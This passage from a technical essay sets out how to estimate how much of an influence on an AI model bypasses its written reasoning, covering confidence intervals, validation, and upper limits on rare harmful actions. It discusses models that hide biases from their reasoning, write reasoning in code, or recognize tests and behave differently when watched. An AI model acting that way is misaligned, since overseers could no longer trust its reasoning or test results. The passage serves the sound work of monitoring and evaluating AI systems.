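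These intervals are fairly narrow only because the total effect is large. Suppose a weak hint raises the probability of the hinted answer from 0.10 to 0.15, and the hinted prompt with plain reasoning gives 0.12. The direct effect is 0.02 and the total effect is 0.05, so NDE/TE is 40%, but its Fieller interval runs from −159% to 225%. The 0.15 corresponds to 60 hinted answers in 400. If there were only 56, the total effect would no longer differ reliably from zero, and the interval would contain every possible number. Estimating the share to within 10 percentage points would take about 24,000 prompts per condition. The interval for the direct effect itself is much more useful, running from −0.02 to 0.06.

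Influences this weak are common. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. The biases that the models seldom cited in their reasoning shifted acceptance rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. For biases of that size, overseers should generally report the direct effect and omit the share.

The bootstrap is a common alternative to Fieller's method. The experimenter draws 400 prompts at random from the original 400, allowing repeats and keeping each prompt's four outcomes together, then recalculates the share. After perhaps 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* applies a version called BCa, which corrects for bias and skew, to the effects rather than to a share. The ordinary bootstrap can mislead for a share when the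 total effect is near zero, because it always produces a finite interval, even when the data rule nothing out.

Both methods also require knowing which observations are independent. A hundred rewordings of each of four invoices are not 400 independent prompts. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) measured how well a wrong answer predicts that human annotators will call the reasoning unfaithful. The interval for the score widened from 0.662–0.734 to 0.616–0.753 when they resampled whole combinations of model and subject instead of single transcripts. Experimenters should resample the largest unit whose members resemble one another, which for the invoice agent might be the supplier.

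### Keeping only the answers that changed

Estimating a bypass share from only the prompts on which the cause changed the answer can produce a large error that more data won't fix. Experimenters often drop the other prompts because those seem to contain no influence to divide between watched and unwatched channels. Dropping them is reasonable when counting how often a model mentions a hint that affected it.

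If, in the weak-hint example, the plain prompt with hinted reasoning gives the hinted answer with probability 0.13, the true bypass share is 40% in both versions. For simplicity, suppose every prompt has the same four probabilities and the model writes fresh reasoning for each condition. A prompt passes the filter if the plain run avoids the hinted answer (probability 0.90) and the hinted run gives it (probability 0.15). About 54 of 400 prompts pass, but the hint adds only 20 hinted answers, so the other 34 pass by chance.

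Among the 54, the total effect is 1.00, because the filter requires it. The filter does not change the results of the two crossed conditions, which remain 0.12 and 0.13. NDE/TE therefore falls from 40% to 12%, while 1 − NIE/TE rises from 40% to 87%. The same experiment could support a claim that the bypass share is small or that it is large, depending on which ratio is reported.

Keeping every prompt is safest. If experimenters must select prompts, they can use cross-fitting, with separate runs for selection and estimation. Selecting whole groups of prompts, as Xiong and colleagues do with their 5% threshold, distorts the estimate less than selecting single prompts.

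### Testing the method on a known answer

A precise estimate can still be wrong, so experimenters need to test the procedure on a system whose bypass share they already know. They can't use ordinary models, whose bypass share isn't known. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) notes that no gold-standard measure of faithfulness exists without ground truth about the model's underlying reasoning.

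Experimenters could test the estimation procedure on a system built to have a known bypass share. Suppose that whenever the prompt contains a hint, software gives the hinted answer in a random 30% of runs. In all other runs, a model that sees only the reasoning chooses the answer. It gives the hinted one with probability 0.10 if the reasoning was written without the hint and 0.50 if it was written with the hint. The overall probability of the hinted answer is then 0.10 with no hint and plain reasoning, 0.37 with a hint and plain reasoning, 0.50 with no hint and hinted reasoning, and 0.65 with a hint and hinted reasoning. NDE/TE is therefore 49% and 1 − NIE/TE is 27%, and a sound procedure should recover both figures. Recovering them would not prove that a real model treats pasted reasoning the way it treats its own.

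Published validation studies have tested related measures, with mixed results. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model to reason in defective ways. One justified an answer already supplied in the prompt, one wrote its reasoning in a code, and one wrote about an unrelated problem. Deleting, paraphrasing and replacing the reasoning each exposed its target defect, though on one task the paraphrasing signal faded as training continued. The deletion test's defect was easy to detect because the prompt still contained the answer after the reasoning was removed.

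Their scores need care too. If p is the answer's probability with the reasoning and q is its probability without, the deletion score is

(log p − log q) / −(log p + log q)

The score is 0.88 when the probability of an answer falls from 0.90 to 0.20, and still 0.82 when it falls from 0.999 to 0.99, even though the reasoning made almost no difference to how often the model gave that answer in the second case. A score near 1 therefore doesn't show that the bypass share is low.

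Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, got their ground truth by editing facts in models. For example, they might edit one copy of a model to treat the singer Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies deny that she is a singer, but for different reasons, so an explanation that is faithful to one is unfaithful to the other. The researchers then checked how often each of six measures scored the faithful explanation higher. The best measure varied with the task and the model, but the one that replaces the reasoning with filler did best overall.

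Angdembay and colleagues tested measures of faithfulness against *FaithCoT-Bench*, a collection of reasoning texts that experts labeled as faithful or unfaithful. A standard measure, which removes one step at a time and tracks the answer's probability, ranked a faithful text above an unfaithful one in only 35% of comparisons, worse than guessing. This may be because the reasoning contains redundant steps when the model has really solved the problem, so removing one has little effect on the answer. A language model prompted to judge the texts scored 78%. But the experts couldn't observe the network's computation either, so their labels are weaker evidence about bypass than a system deliberately built with a known bypass would be.

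Angdembay and colleagues also found that probes trained on artificial examples, written by models told to answer first and justify the answer afterward, failed to recognize the unfaithful reasoning that the experts had labeled. Probes trained on answers that a hint had changed did better, but only for some models and data sources. A method that passes tests on built-in bypass may therefore fail on bypass that arises naturally. None of these studies had a known bypass share to check an estimate against.

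### Causes nobody has named

Experimenters can vary only the causes they can name, but overseers worry most about influences nobody has thought of. Some causes are also hard to switch off. If a model acquired a goal during training, experimenters can't remove it by editing the prompt, so they can't compare the model's behavior with and without the goal this way.

Automation can add to the list of named causes. In Arcuschin and colleagues' system, a language model reads 30 inputs from a task and proposes attributes that might matter. The system then adds or removes each attribute in hundreds or thousands of inputs and checks whether the decisions change and whether the reasoning cites the attribute. It found that the reasoning model QwQ-32B favored job applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description did not mention languages. To test the system, the researchers gave a model secret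 biases through its instructions. The system detected 85% of them and correctly excluded every bias that the model stated openly. An experimenter could run the four-condition swap on each attribute the system finds. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't find a cause the language model never proposes.

A broad sample of named causes might predict the bypass share of an unnamed one, because the same network handles them all. If bypass depends mostly on how the network uses its own text, causes that look very different should have similar shares. Xiong and colleagues found some indirect evidence for this. Monitorability scores on science, programming and general questions tended to rise and fall together across their training runs, which suggests a shared factor.

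Their mathematics scores fit the pattern less well, and the mathematics tests used different hints. The type of hint also made a large difference to the direct and indirect effects in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. Metadata hints mostly bypassed the reasoning, while black-square hints acted mostly through it, so results from one would have been a poor guide to the other.

Even a random sample of causes would support only a weak conclusion. Suppose experimenters drew 20 types of cause at random from all possible types and found a bypass share below 50% for every one. At 95% confidence, up to 14% of all types could still have a share above 50%. Running more prompts for each type would not lower that limit, because the sample would still contain only 20 types. In practice, experimenters cannot draw at random because no list of all possible types exists. They test the types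 a person can describe and write into a prompt, which may also be the ones a model can most easily write about.

A broad sample therefore supports predictions about further causes of the same general kind, and little more. Experimenters can test whether predictions hold for other types of cause by leaving out whole types, predicting their shares from the rest and publishing the errors. If the predictions for known types miss by 30 percentage points, nobody should rely on similar predictions for unknown types.

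Another approach is to count failures without considering their causes. A 1953 estimate by I. J. Good and Alan Turing divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations to give the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. If 1,000 test sessions included 12 types of failure that occurred only once, the chance that the next session contains a new type would be about 1.2%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an upper limit on this chance that stays valid however often a developer checks it and whenever testing stops.

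This limit covers failures whose causes no one has named, which a bypass share can't do. But it is valid only if the test sessions resemble real use, or differ from it in a known way, and someone recognizes each failure. If an agent approved a fraudulent invoice and the reviewers saw nothing wrong, the failure would not be counted. The limit also does not separate failures that bypass the reasoning from those that pass through it.

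### When the model recognizes the test

All these estimates assume that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. Suppose the invoice agent recognizes 90% of the trials as tests and ignores the supplier's name in those, while in real use the name has a direct effect of 0.25. The experiment would measure an effect of about 0.025, and more trials would narrow the interval around that figure without correcting the error.

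Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a general reason why more testing may not help. If a model adopts a single strategy whenever it detects a test, every result reflects that strategy, so the results can't be added up as independent evidence.

The swap might even reveal the test, because a model could detect that the pasted reasoning is unlike its own. Korbak and colleagues left open for research whether having information about a monitor makes a model's reasoning less monitorable.

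Evaluators can reduce the risk by drawing prompts from real traffic. They can also estimate the share separately on realistic and obviously artificial prompts. Probes for evaluation awareness might help sort the prompts, though current probes are unreliable on single transcripts. A large difference between the two estimates would be a clear warning, but a small one would be only mildly reassuring, since the model might recognize both kinds of prompt as tests, or neither.

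### Rare harms

An average can also hide the cases that matter most. Suppose ordinary causes have a bypass share of 5%, and one equally strong cause, present in one case in 10,000, bypasses the reasoning completely. The average share is then 5.01%, which no realistic experiment could distinguish from 5%, even if the rare cause led to every serious harm.

For rare harms, it makes more sense to count harmful actions on the direct path. The experimenter adds a cause to the prompt, keeps the plain reasoning in place and checks whether the agent does something harmful. If no harmful action occurs in 3,000 independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its probability is the value of p that satisfies

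(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

If 3,000 trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.001, or 0.1%. A quick approximation of this limit is 3 divided by the number of trials. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) calls such limits classical, citing work from 1934 and 1983. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) explains that multiplying the failure rate by the volume of use gives the expected number of failures. A perfect record in 3,000 trials is therefore compatible with 1,000 harmful actions in a million. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

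The trials also have to be independent. If the 3,000 trials consist of 30 scenarios with 100 runs each, and a scenario either always or never produces the harm, the experiment contains only 30 independent observations and the upper limit is 9.5%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found this kind of problem in developers' published results. One result from OpenAI came from repeated runs of a single task, while one from Anthropic counted tasks with 30 attempts each. Neither count can be treated directly as the number of independent trials. A reported rate of 0% with no denominator may not even mean that zero failures occurred.

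Kaur calculates how much evidence a clean record provides. If a harm would occur in 1% of trials, 299 clean trials are enough to keep the chance of missing it below 5%. Distinguishing a rate of 1 in 1,000 from a rate half as high is much harder. A clean result on 520 prompts is 77% as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so it is almost no evidence for either. Tests that separate dangerous systems from safe ones are far more efficient. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a test succeeds against 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones. If that test fails once, the failure provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts in the comparison above.

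Developers can also learn from prompts that have not yet produced a harmful output. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated the probability that each query would produce one, then extrapolated from the ten riskiest queries to larger numbers of queries. For example, the riskiest query in 100 might have a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 a probability of 10⁻⁴. If the exponent keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest in 100,000 should have a probability of about 1.7%.

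In tests on attempts to get instructions for dangerous substances, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. The same method could be applied to the direct path by measuring each prompt's probability of a harmful action while the plain reasoning stays in place. It would still assume that real use resembles the test prompts and that the pattern continues beyond the data. A hidden trigger unlike any test prompt would break that pattern.

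### What each figure supports in a safety case

A developer who argues that a system is safe to deploy could cite an average share, a worst-case share or an upper limit. They support different claims:

| Figure | Claim it can support | What still needs separate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Average share over tested causes | One version of the model routes less of the tested influences around its text than another version does | That harmful influences resemble the average |
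| Highest share among tested causes | For every tested type, at least a stated part of the effect passes through the text | That untested causes are no worse, and that a monitor recognizes what passes through |
| Upper limit on harmful actions by the direct path | Such actions are rarer than a stated rate under the tested conditions | That real use matches those conditions, and that the remaining harm is tolerable |

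The average is most useful for tracking a model through training or across releases, because many of its errors will be similar each time. On its own, it is poor evidence that overseers would see a dangerous influence.

The highest share is more relevant, but it must be corrected because selecting the highest of several estimates biases it upward. If 20 types of cause all had a true share of 36%, and each condition used 400 separate prompts, the highest of the 20 estimates would be about 43% by chance alone. Experimenters should rerun the type with the highest estimate on fresh prompts before they publish a figure for it.

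The upper limit comes closest to what a safety case needs, because it concerns harmful actions and can be compared with the damage they would do. A limit of 1,000 wrong approvals in a million may be acceptable if accountants can find and reverse the payments, but it would be far too high for an action that nobody can undo. That kind of action would need a safeguard that works whatever the model writes, such as requiring a person to approve it first.
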